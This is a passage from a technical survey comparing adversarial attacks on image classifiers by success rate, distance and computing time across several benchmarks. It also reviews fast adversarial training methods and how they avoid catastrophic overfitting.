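ZOO took about 20 minutes for the same attack on a local graphics card. Services may also charge for each request or block accounts that send thousands of nearly identical images. Developers who test their own model don't face these obstacles, so for them more queries only add computing time.

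### Errors that gradient attacks miss

Developers have access to their model's gradients, but attacks that don't use them can still find errors that PGD misses. For example, scaling up the logits can stop a gradient attack but doesn't affect a label-only attack, because the labels stay the same.

The Boundary Attack succeeded against defensive distillation, with changes 8% larger than on the ordinary network for MNIST and 52% larger for CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump fooled a distilled MNIST network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It also works on models that have no gradient and on some that randomize their outputs. Against a defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, it succeeded on 82% of images with 2,000 queries, although random outputs near the decision boundary slowed its binary search.

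Square Attack's results are the most useful for testing because they give the success rate at a fixed ε, as PGD's do. The table shows the robust accuracy that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured. Logit squeezing is a defence that penalises large logits during training.

| Model | Budget | PGD, one run | PGD with restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | ℓ2, 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% (100 restarts) | 16.7% |
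| Mądry, MNIST | ℓ2, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 restarts) | 2.4% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 restarts) | 2.6% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 restarts) | 7.2% |

On the Mądry model, testing only with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 would have given a robust accuracy of at least 36%, when the true figure was at most 2.4%. PGD with many restarts was stronger than Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 model, so neither attack can replace the other. AutoAttack includes Square Attack alongside gradient attacks.

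Attacks that avoid computing gradients can still fail. ZOO estimates the same gradient that PGD computes, so a model whose scores are flat around each image defeats both. SignHunter, another score-based attack, did far worse than PGD against the Mądry model, leaving it with 95.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which is only 0.07 for a 784-pixel image at this budget. The model had been trained to withstand changes of 0.3 in every pixel. Label-only attacks depend on clear answers near the decision boundary, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a model could disrupt them by answering "unknown" whenever its confidence is low.

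## What do side-by-side measurements show, and why do they disagree?

In the two largest comparisons of running time, attacks with many gradient steps, such as PGD and Auto-PGD, found more errors than FGSM, or errors closer to the original input, and took much less time than C&W. C&W, DeepFool and several black-box attacks do well in some published tests and badly in others, mostly because the researchers defined success differently, used different software and settings, and attacked different models.

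### Success and time on four sets of images

Brunner and colleagues tested 17 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and ISIC-2019 (photographs of skin lesions in eight classes). They attacked three networks on each dataset. For the colour images, they adapted ImageNet-trained versions of EfficientNetV2, ConvNeXt and Xception, and resized every image to 128 × 128 pixels. For MNIST, they trained three small convolutional networks.

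The study ran each attack, untargeted, on 250 random images that the model had classified correctly, or 100 for the slowest attacks, including C&W and HopSkipJump. It recorded the success rate and the mean time per image on a Tesla V100 graphics card. The table shows results for one of the three MNIST networks and for EfficientNetV2 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST seconds | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 seconds |
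|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 66% | 0.01 | 71% | 0.40 |
| BIM | 96% | 0.37 | 100% | 3.98 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 98% | 0.18 | 100% | 4.01 |
| Auto-PGD, ℓ∞ | 100% | 0.26 | 100% | 6.28 |
| DeepFool | 99% | 0.14 | 100% | 3.57 |
| C&W, ℓ∞ | 71% | 23.7 | 83% | 396 |
| C&W, ℓ2 | 5% | 5.8 | 3% | 125 |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 65% | 0.08 | 92% | 0.35 |
| GeoDA, ℓ∞ | 100% | 0.95 | 82% | 21.1 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 2.37 | 95% | 28.3 |
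| HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ | 99% | 16.4 | 96% | 151 |
| ZOO | 2% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten times as long as FGSM and fooled the model on every image. C&W in ℓ∞ took 99 times as long as PGD but fooled it on fewer images. PGD, Auto-PGD, BIM and DeepFool can't be ranked by success on this test, because all four are close to 100% and one percentage point is only two or three of the 250 images.

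The results depended more on the dataset than on the network. PGD took between 3.8 and 4.8 seconds on the three CIFAR-10 networks, but about 0.2 seconds on the MNIST networks. Square Attack's success rate was about 65% on MNIST and about 90% on the colour images.

Brunner and colleagues judge an attack suitable for training if it is fast and has a medium to high success rate, and suitable for verification if it has a high success rate, even if it is slow. They don't define "fast", "medium" or "high" numerically. They also didn't train any model on the adversarial examples, so their judgments about training are predictions based on speed and success rate. All the networks they tested were undefended, which makes the results less informative about verification, where the difficult cases are models with some resistance to attack.

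### The ratings behind the test

To choose attacks, Brunner and colleagues drew on an earlier classification, which they attribute to a review of 78 papers by Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2022), *Adversarial Training Methods for Deep Learning*. It rates each attack by the computation it needs and by its accuracy in causing errors. The review's own tables support only part of it:

| Attack | Computation and accuracy, as attributed to the review | Entry in the review's tables |
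|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Low, medium | Low computation, low precision |
| PGD and BIM | Low, medium | Higher computation than FGSM, high precision |
| L-BFGS and JSMA | High, high | Possibly too complex for training |
| C&W | Very high, high | Higher computation, but more efficient than JSMA |
| Auto-PGD and Wasserstein attack | Low, high | None |
| Boundary Attack | Both lower than C&W | None |
| Square Attack and HopSkipJump | Low, medium | None |
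| GeoDA | Medium, high | None |

The last six attacks don't appear in the review's reference list either. Brunner and colleagues mention adding their own research, which may be the source of those ratings.

The review is also a weak basis for advice on verification, because Zhao and colleagues selected papers about adversarial training and defence. Their table lists 39 papers that train with PGD or BIM, but only one each for JSMA, L-BFGS and C&W. They add that few researchers train with JSMA or C&W, so other disadvantages of these two attacks may still emerge.

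Some of the ratings conflict with what Brunner and colleagues later measured. HopSkipJump, rated low in computation, took between 82 and 185 seconds per colour image and was one of the slowest attacks in the test. The Wasserstein attack, which measures a change by how far it moves brightness across the image, was rated the same as Auto-PGD in speed and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with EfficientNetV2, it took at least five times as long as Auto-PGD and succeeded on 65% to 71% of images. PGD and BIM, rated medium in accuracy, succeeded on at least 95% of images in every ℓ∞ test.

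### One ε in three norms

Several attacks did far worse in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms than in ℓ∞. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with EfficientNetV2:

| Attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 48% | 2% |
| Auto-PGD | 100% | 53% | 1% |
| FGSM | 71% | 11% | 1% |
| Square Attack | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| GeoDA | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| HopSkipJump | 96% | 98% | not tested |

In Brunner and colleagues' measurements, PGD, Auto-PGD, FGSM and Square Attack almost stopped working in ℓ1. All four work within a fixed perturbation limit, ε. GeoDA and HopSkipJump look for the smallest change and need no ε, and the norm made little difference to their success. The most likely explanation is that Brunner and colleagues used the same value of ε in every norm, but this is an inference because they report no ε, step size or number of iterations.

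The same ε allows very different changes in each norm. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 entries. If ε is 0.1 in ℓ∞, an attack can change every entry by 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. The ℓ2 length of that change is 0.1 × √49,152, or about 22, which is 222 times ε. An attack that spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 evenly can change each entry by only about a ninth of one level. In ℓ1, the budget of 0.1 limits the sum of all changes, so changing a single entry by 25 levels uses it up.

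The gap between datasets fits this explanation too. PGD in ℓ2 succeeded on 48% of these CIFAR-10 images but only 5% of the MNIST images. Rony and colleagues found adversarial examples at an average ℓ2 distance of about 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on MNIST. A single budget between those values would be enough for many CIFAR-10 images but very few MNIST images. The match is only rough, because the networks and image sizes differed.

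These low success rates are therefore poor evidence that PGD or Auto-PGD is weak in ℓ1 and ℓ2. When Cinà and colleagues searched for a suitable ε for each image, Auto-PGD tied with DDN for the highest ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10.

### Success at any distance

The opposite problem affects attacks that have no budget. In the test by Brunner and colleagues, DeepFool fooled EfficientNetV2 on every CIFAR-10 image and took less time than PGD. But in all four datasets, some of its changes completely covered the original picture. Square Attack sometimes turned the whole image a single colour or inverted its colours. Universal adversarial perturbation, which looks for one change that works on many images, also made pictures unrecognisable. The researchers call this overfitting and exclude these attacks from their recommendations despite the high success rates.

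DeepFool normally makes very small changes. It may have failed here because the software gave it probabilities instead of logits, which would distort its estimate of the distance to the boundary. The networks in this test do end in a softmax layer, which outputs probabilities, but Brunner and colleagues don't investigate the cause. Suppose there are two classes, the right logit leads by 10, and the gradient of that lead has length 20. DeepFool divides the lead by the gradient's length, so it estimates a distance of 0.5. For the same prediction in probabilities, the lead is almost 1 but the gradient's length is only about 0.0018, so the estimate is about 550. No change to a 128 × 128 colour image can have an ℓ2 length above 222, so a single step of that size could overwrite the picture.

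Square Attack's damage to the images suggests a large ℓ∞ budget. With an ε of 8/255, no pixel could change more than about 3% of its range, which isn't enough to invert an image's colours. A large budget would also help explain why PGD, BIM and Auto-PGD all succeeded almost every time.

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both start from an image that the model already gets wrong. Without a distance limit, they count as successful even if they stop after the first step, and fail only if they can't find a starting point. Their success rates of 89% to 100% therefore show little about how close the adversarial examples were to the original images. Being able to succeed before converging also helps explain how the Boundary Attack could take 28 seconds here, when Brendel and colleagues needed 1.2 million queries per image to make it converge.

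C&W in ℓ2 and ZOO, by contrast, had success rates of only 3% and 1% on CIFAR-10, although in their original papers both fooled undefended CIFAR-10 models on every image. ZOO took more than three minutes per image in its original test and less than half a second here, so it probably stopped after very few iterations. The cause of C&W's failure is less clear. It may have run for too few steps or used a loss computed from probabilities, which Carlini and Wagner had already found to work badly.

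### Scoring every budget at once

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to avoid choosing a single ε. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Most of the nine models had some defence. For each image, the benchmark records the closest adversarial example that each attack finds within 2,000 passes.

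For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark has to search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap by binary search. It allows ten runs, which share the 2,000 passes, so PGD gets about 100 steps per run.

The score, called optimality, compares curves of robust accuracy against ε. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest change that any attack found, and these changes together give the curve of an imaginary best attack. The point where that curve reaches zero is ε₀. A box as high as the model's clean accuracy and as wide as ε₀ represents an attack that never succeeds. The score is then

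> optimality = (area of the box − area under the attack's curve) / (area of the box − area under the best curve)

An attack scores 100% if it matches the smallest known change on every image, and 0% if it finds nothing within ε₀. Its final score on a dataset is the average over all models.

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, so ε₀ is 1.0. Each image adds ε₀ minus its distance to an attack's total. The best attack's total is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3. If another attack finds changes of 0.3 and 0.6 and fails on the third image, which adds 0, its total is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Its score is 1.1/1.3, or about 85%.

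This example shows a weakness of the score for testing defences. The attack missed one image in three at ε = 1.0, but this did not lower its score because the hardest image has no weight. More generally, images that are easy to attack count most. The score is also relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so adding a better attack would lower the scores of the existing ones.

The table shows ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. Success here means finding an adversarial example at any distance.

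| Attack | Success | Optimality | Passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 100% | 97.6% | 1,213 | 626 |
| Auto-PGD | 100% | 97.5% | 1,530 | 712 |
| BIM | 99.9% | 94.6% | 1,988 | 692 |
| PGD | 100% | 93.2% | 1,990 | 282 |
| FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% | 60 | 8 |
| C&W | 86.2% | 62.5% | 1,961 | 2,314 |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 46.8% | 257 | 64 |
| BB | 42.9% | 32.0% | 941 | 139 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the last four attacks because their figures come from the benchmark's list of worst performers, which gives the weakest of several similar implementations. The figures for the first four come from the best implementation.

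Even so, the results explain much of the disagreement about DeepFool and C&W. DeepFool succeeds 98.3% of the time if any distance counts, but gets less than half the possible score when the score depends on distance. C&W scored about the same as FGSM and took almost 300 times as long. However, Cinà and colleagues shortened C&W's usual runs and its search for the constant to fit 2,000 passes. Their test shows that C&W does poorly with that few passes, but didn't measure how well it does with its usual number. In Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ∞ tests with the full search, C&W found changes about as small as BIM's. The pass limit probably also explains why C&W took only 8 times as long as PGD here, compared with 99 times in the test by Brunner and colleagues.

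BB is easy to confuse with the earlier Boundary Attack, partly because Brendel helped to develop both. BB uses gradients to move along the decision boundary, whereas the Boundary Attack uses only the model's predicted labels. AttackBench includes no black-box attacks, so it provides no evidence about the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump or Square Attack. BB's low score may reflect a software problem. BB starts from an image the model already gets wrong, so it should rarely fail when a perturbation of any size counts as success. Cinà and colleagues also found that its original code crashes unless every starting image is misclassified.

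### The same attack in different software

On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original implementation of Auto-PGD has an optimality of 39.1%, compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. In ℓ2, the figures are 36.2% and 95.9%. These gaps are larger than the one between FGSM and Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss, but they did not test whether this accounts for the whole gap. The original code was among the best in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, so an implementation that does well on one dataset may not do well on another.

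A different default lowered Auto-PGD's score in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the only attack library that Brunner and colleagues describe. ART's version makes five random starts for each ε instead of the original's one, so it uses up its passes before the benchmark can try smaller values of ε. Its ℓ1 optimality on CIFAR-10 was about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original. Five random starts could well help in a test with one fixed ε and no pass limit.

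The software library used to run an attack affects its running time as well as its success. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 DeepFool took 21 seconds in Foolbox and 318 seconds in ART, and the slower version also found larger changes to the images. ART ran about five backward passes for every forward pass, while Foolbox ran one.

AdvLib was also the only library that allowed a different ε for each image in a batch. The search for the smallest ε soon requires different values for different images, so other libraries may have had to process them in smaller groups. This could be why targeted Auto-PGD took twice as long as AdvLib's PGD on CIFAR-10 despite making far fewer passes. On ImageNet, where the best version of targeted Auto-PGD came from AdvLib, it took 359 seconds.

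Cinà and colleagues ran almost all the attacks with default settings, so their scores reflect what a developer would get by installing a library and running it. An expert could get better results from several of the low-scoring attacks. The same caution applies to any comparison that names an attack but doesn't identify the code and settings.

### Rankings change with the data and the model

The ranking can still depend on the model when the software, pass limit and score are fixed. In AttackBench, a different ℓ1 attack came first on each of four CIFAR-10 models. ALMA, a newer minimum-norm attack, led on the undefended model, and PDPGD, another minimum-norm attack, led on a model with a certified defence. FMN led on a model trained to lower its confidence on altered inputs, and a targeted version of Auto-PGD led on a model that masks its gradients. The ℓ∞ results were more consistent, as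 either the targeted or the ordinary version of Auto-PGD came first on the undefended, certified and confidence-trained models.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of result from a much broader experiment, which split well-known attacks into components and recombined them. Each attack has a loss (four options), a rule for turning the class gradients into a direction (three), a norm (three) and an optimiser (four). It may also use a random start, C&W's change of variables, or both. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

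They ran these attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of clothing pictures called Fashion-MNIST, and four datasets about phishing websites, malware and network intrusions. They also included computing time in the budget:

> budget used = size of the change + θ × computing time

When θ = 0, time doesn't count, as in most studies. A higher θ describes an attacker with less computing power. As in AttackBench, Sheatsley and colleagues compared each attack's accuracy curve with a curve showing the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. No single attack matched that curve at every budget.

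They then measured how well a ranking from one setting predicted the ranking in another:

- Rankings carried over poorly between norms, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞.
- In ℓ∞, the MNIST ranking predicted the Fashion-MNIST ranking almost perfectly, and the rankings on the two network-intrusion datasets also matched closely. The CIFAR-10 ranking matched no other dataset in any norm.
- Counting time hardly changed the ℓ∞ ranking on MNIST but changed the ℓ0 ranking considerably.
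- Adversarial training could almost reverse the order. The ten best attacks on an ordinary MNIST model, in ℓ2 with time ignored, had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one.

The ranking of individual components changed too. Cross-entropy beat DLR in about half of the comparisons on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and in 96% of those on adversarially trained ones. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the adversarially trained models were trained with cross-entropy, using PGD examples built with the same loss. DLR did better on average in the tests by Croce and Hein, but even there cross-entropy was slightly ahead when fixed-step PGD attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

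C&W's change of variables made attacks worse in all 86 comparisons where it had a statistically significant effect. Random starts helped in 51 of 83. These results are for recombined attacks, which don't always include every feature of the original attacks.

The experiment also shows that a threshold can distort a ranking. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked attacks by the budget they needed to push accuracy below 1%. DeepFool and FAB never reached that level, so they counted as needing an infinite budget. Yet both sharply lowered accuracy while barely changing the images, and their curves looked clearly better than C&W's. A developer would prefer DeepFool or FAB for finding out how soon a model starts to fail, but C&W for causing an error on nearly every image.

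Results also differ between networks in smaller studies. *Testing the limits* (2025) compares FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W on five networks, from a simple fully connected one to MobileNetV2 and VGG11. It uses MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and repeats each experiment five times. According to a reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), the small LeNet network sometimes resisted attacks better than the larger ones. The metrics that the reviewer lists cover accuracy and confidence but not computing time, so they can't be used to compare the attacks' success relative to the computing time they need. Another reviewer complained that a revised draft still lacked the attacks' settings, which readers need to compare its success rates with those of other studies.

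### Attack time and training time

Whether an attack is fast enough for training depends on how long the training takes. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, Meyers (2025) reports that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, or time proportional to the size of the task. Meyers argues that this gives attackers a computational advantage over defenders. Meyers also proposes a metric, the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, to predict failures under attack so that developers can reject vulnerable designs early.

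The timings of Brunner and colleagues illustrate the problem. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 13 epochs. The table shows how long each attack would take at the measured speeds if it ran once on each of the 50,000 training images in every epoch:

| Attack | Seconds per image | One epoch | 13 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.40 | 5.6 hours | 3 days |
| PGD | 4.01 | 56 hours | 30 days |
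| Auto-PGD | 6.28 | 87 hours | 47 days |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ | 151 | 88 days | 3.1 years |
| C&W, ℓ∞ | 396 | 229 days | 8.2 years |

By this measure, even PGD would be impractical on one graphics card, although Brunner and colleagues describe its running time as low. The figures probably overstate the time needed in training. Rony and colleagues needed less than 0.005 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 100 gradient steps. Their network was smaller and their images had a sixteenth as many pixels, but they also processed 1,000 images per batch. Brunner and colleagues don't report their batch size. If they attacked images one at a time or in small groups, most of the graphics card would have been idle, and the same attack could run much faster during training.

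## Which attacks suit adversarial training?

For most image classifiers, the realistic choice is between PGD with a handful of steps and a one-step attack with protection against catastrophic overfitting. In the largest controlled comparison, from 2026, the best one-step methods came within about half a percentage point of PGD's robust accuracy in a little over a third of the time. C&W and black-box attacks need far more computation per image, and the extra computation rarely helps a trainer who has the model's gradients.

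### Passes, epochs and hours

Adversarial training with an attack of K gradient steps takes K + 1 forward-backward pairs per image per epoch, so training time should be proportional to K + 1 times the number of epochs. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) provides a good check of this rule. Wong, Rice and Kolter timed three kinds of adversarial training on the same CIFAR-10 network and graphics card, and looked for the fewest epochs that gave 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

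| Training | Pairs per image per epoch | Seconds per epoch | Epochs needed | Pairs per image in total | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, 8 replays | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |

An epoch of PGD training took 8.0 times as long as an epoch of Free training, and an epoch of FGSM training took 1.9 times as long, almost exactly the ratios expected from the number of pairs. Free and PGD training took the same total time because both used 80 pairs per image.

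Shafahi and co-authors introduced "free" adversarial training in 2019. Their method uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. It moves the perturbation by a full ε along the sign of the pixel gradient and updates the weights at the same time. It repeats this several times on the same batch, so the perturbation improves over a few steps, as in PGD. To compensate, it makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset. The 80 epochs in the table are ten passes with eight replays of each batch. The drawback is that the weights have already changed when the model trains on the new perturbation, so the attack is always slightly out of date.

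FGSM with a random start is PGD with a single step of size 1.25ε. Wong and colleagues developed it after asking why models trained with Free training resisted PGD attacks when models trained with ordinary FGSM did not. Free training starts each batch from the previous batch's perturbation, which is very unlikely to be a good starting point for the new images, so they guessed that any nonzero start would work.

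Most of the time saved by these methods came from changes to the training setup rather than from faster attacks. On the hardware used by Wong and colleagues, the public code for the original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues took 83 hours, and the code for Free training took 11. Wong and colleagues then used a different network, half-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run. With those changes, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, about 280 times faster than the original PGD code. Replacing PGD with FGSM made training another 2.8 times faster.

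They also trained each method for longer and measured robust accuracy with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, 8 replays | 46.2% | 20.9 |
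| PGD, 7 steps | 50.7% | 68.8 |

The paper describes FGSM training with a random start as just as effective as PGD training. That is fair for the 45% target, but PGD training ended 4.6 points higher when it had more time. On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12 hours, compared with 52 for Free training (39 with the same number format). Robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 was nearly equal, at 43.4% for FGSM and 43.3% for Free, and at 4/255 it was slightly higher with Free training.

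When FGSM training works, the robustness it produces is real and not an artifact of weak test attacks. Wong and colleagues checked two small MNIST networks with an exact verifier as well as attacks. The verifier proved 96.8% of test images safe at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### What catastrophic overfitting looks like

Both runs that ended at 0% had suffered catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks this failure in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Within a single epoch, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have seen a sudden improvement.

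In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated the experiment and saved the model every 25 batches. The collapse took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The images classified with the smallest margin tended to fail first, some of them 100 batches or more before the typical image.

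Weak multi-step attacks can miss the collapse too. After it began, PGD with three steps of 2/255 showed robust accuracy rising to 86%. Wong and colleagues had more success using five steps on a single training batch to decide when to stop, which let them end training just before the collapse. In the run where attacks started from the original image, the resulting model had 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71% because training had stopped early. A safer check is to run PGD with ten or more steps on a few hundred held-out images every epoch, which takes little time compared with training.

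### Why one step stops finding the worst case

FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box when the loss is linear there, since the gradient is then the same at every point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

> gradient alignment = E [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change of up to ε in each pixel, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was about 0.85 in their untrained network, which explains why FGSM training works at first. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch of the collapse. Until then, the PGD loss was never more than 5% higher than the FGSM loss.

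A simple example shows how a model can pass every FGSM test and still be vulnerable. Let t be the distance moved in the FGSM direction, so that t = 1 is the full step, and compare the right class's lead under two formulas:

| t | Before the collapse: 2 − 3t | After the collapse: 2 − 12t + 12t² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |

Before the collapse, the model misclassifies the example at the full step (t = 1), so the loss there is high and the next update corrects the weights. After the collapse, the model classifies that example correctly but misclassifies the one halfway along the step. FGSM produces only the example at t = 1, where the loss is now low, so the update contains no information about the error in between. PGD would find that error because it recomputes the gradient after each small step.

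In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) found this pattern in real networks by plotting cross-sections of the decision boundary. A new boundary appears along the FGSM direction, after which small steps fool the model more often than full ones. A model they trained with single-step DeepFool also collapsed, but without a new boundary. Instead, the attack's perturbations shrank until they had no effect. The weakness therefore seems to come from relying on one linear approximation, not just from FGSM's fixed step size.

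Shortly before robustness collapses, FGSM produces a few examples whose loss is lower than that of the original image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples. A drop in the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions is a similar warning sign. In Pan's runs, it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, too quickly to show up in a record kept once per epoch.

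Researchers have not settled what starts catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, but they could not find an equivalent filter in deep networks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a trigger pattern instead of the image's content.

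Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights. Moving in a straight line from robust weights to collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. If the training loss is almost flat along that path, ordinary updates do little to bring the weights back. This explains why models rarely recover on their own, but it is less clear why they drift in that direction.

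### What the remedies do and what they add

*SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast training method, sorts many earlier remedies into those that add noise, those that adapt the step size and those that start from a better perturbation. Other remedies add a penalty to the training loss.

A random start needs no extra passes, but training still collapses at a larger ε. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests on CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Two-step PGD and Free training also collapsed, at somewhat larger values of ε.

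Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM only produces corners of the box of allowed perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner. The resulting model had 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the box made no difference.

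Their own explanation was that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping, its root-mean-square size is about 7/255 per pixel instead of 8/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With early stopping in every case, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% with the random start, while the full step reached 36.4%.

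Noise-FGSM (N-FGSM), from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, is hard to square with that account. It adds stronger noise and leaves out the clipping step:

> x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with η uniform between −2ε and 2ε in each pixel

If the noise and the gradient sign are independent, N-FGSM's perturbation has a root-mean-square size of about 12/255 per pixel at ε = 8/255, well above that of plain FGSM, and a single pixel can move by as much as 3ε. Yet N-FGSM avoided the collapse at budgets where the random-start method, which uses smaller perturbations, did not. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as data augmentation and keeps the loss surface smooth, so the gradient stays informative over the whole step.

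Clipping can also undo much of the gradient step after a large random move. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had found this independently. Leaving out the clip after an ordinary random start raised robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.6% and the largest workable ε from 8/255 to 11/255. Neither change adds any passes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But because the penalty is built from gradients, training requires differentiating through a gradient computation, and it took about three times as long as with FGSM.

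FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations stored for the same images earlier in training. This spreads a multi-step attack over several epochs, but storing the perturbations takes extra memory. FGSM-UAP avoids storing perturbations for each image by starting from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast training often use different networks, schedules and amounts of data, which makes their results hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented 21 methods in one code base to remove these differences. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, allowed no extra data, and trained for 100 epochs with three random seeds. For each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. The table gives robust accuracy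 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, followed by training time:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3%, 1,996 s | 16.6%, 2,072 s | 14.9%, 8,109 s |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1%, 1,902 s | 21.4%, 2,066 s | 16.3%, 8,129 s |
| Free | 44.3%, 1,979 s | 21.8%, 1,981 s | 13.5%, 8,293 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8%, 1,941 s | 24.9%, 2,063 s | 18.8%, 8,163 s |
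| GradAlign | 48.0%, 5,612 s | 25.4%, 5,613 s | 17.9%, 35,944 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9%, 2,647 s | 26.3%, 2,657 s | 19.6%, 11,200 s |
| LIET | 50.0%, 2,605 s | 26.6%, 2,344 s | 19.9%, 11,463 s |
| PGD | 44.3%, 6,954 s | 21.4%, 6,724 s | 17.0%, 28,575 s |
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.5%, 7,027 s | 26.9%, 7,015 s | 19.8%, 28,573 s |

LIET, a 2025 method by Pan, Yao and two co-authors, prevents the collapse by removing label information during training. The benchmark's designers also invented LIET, which is one of the best entries, but they have published their code and settings.

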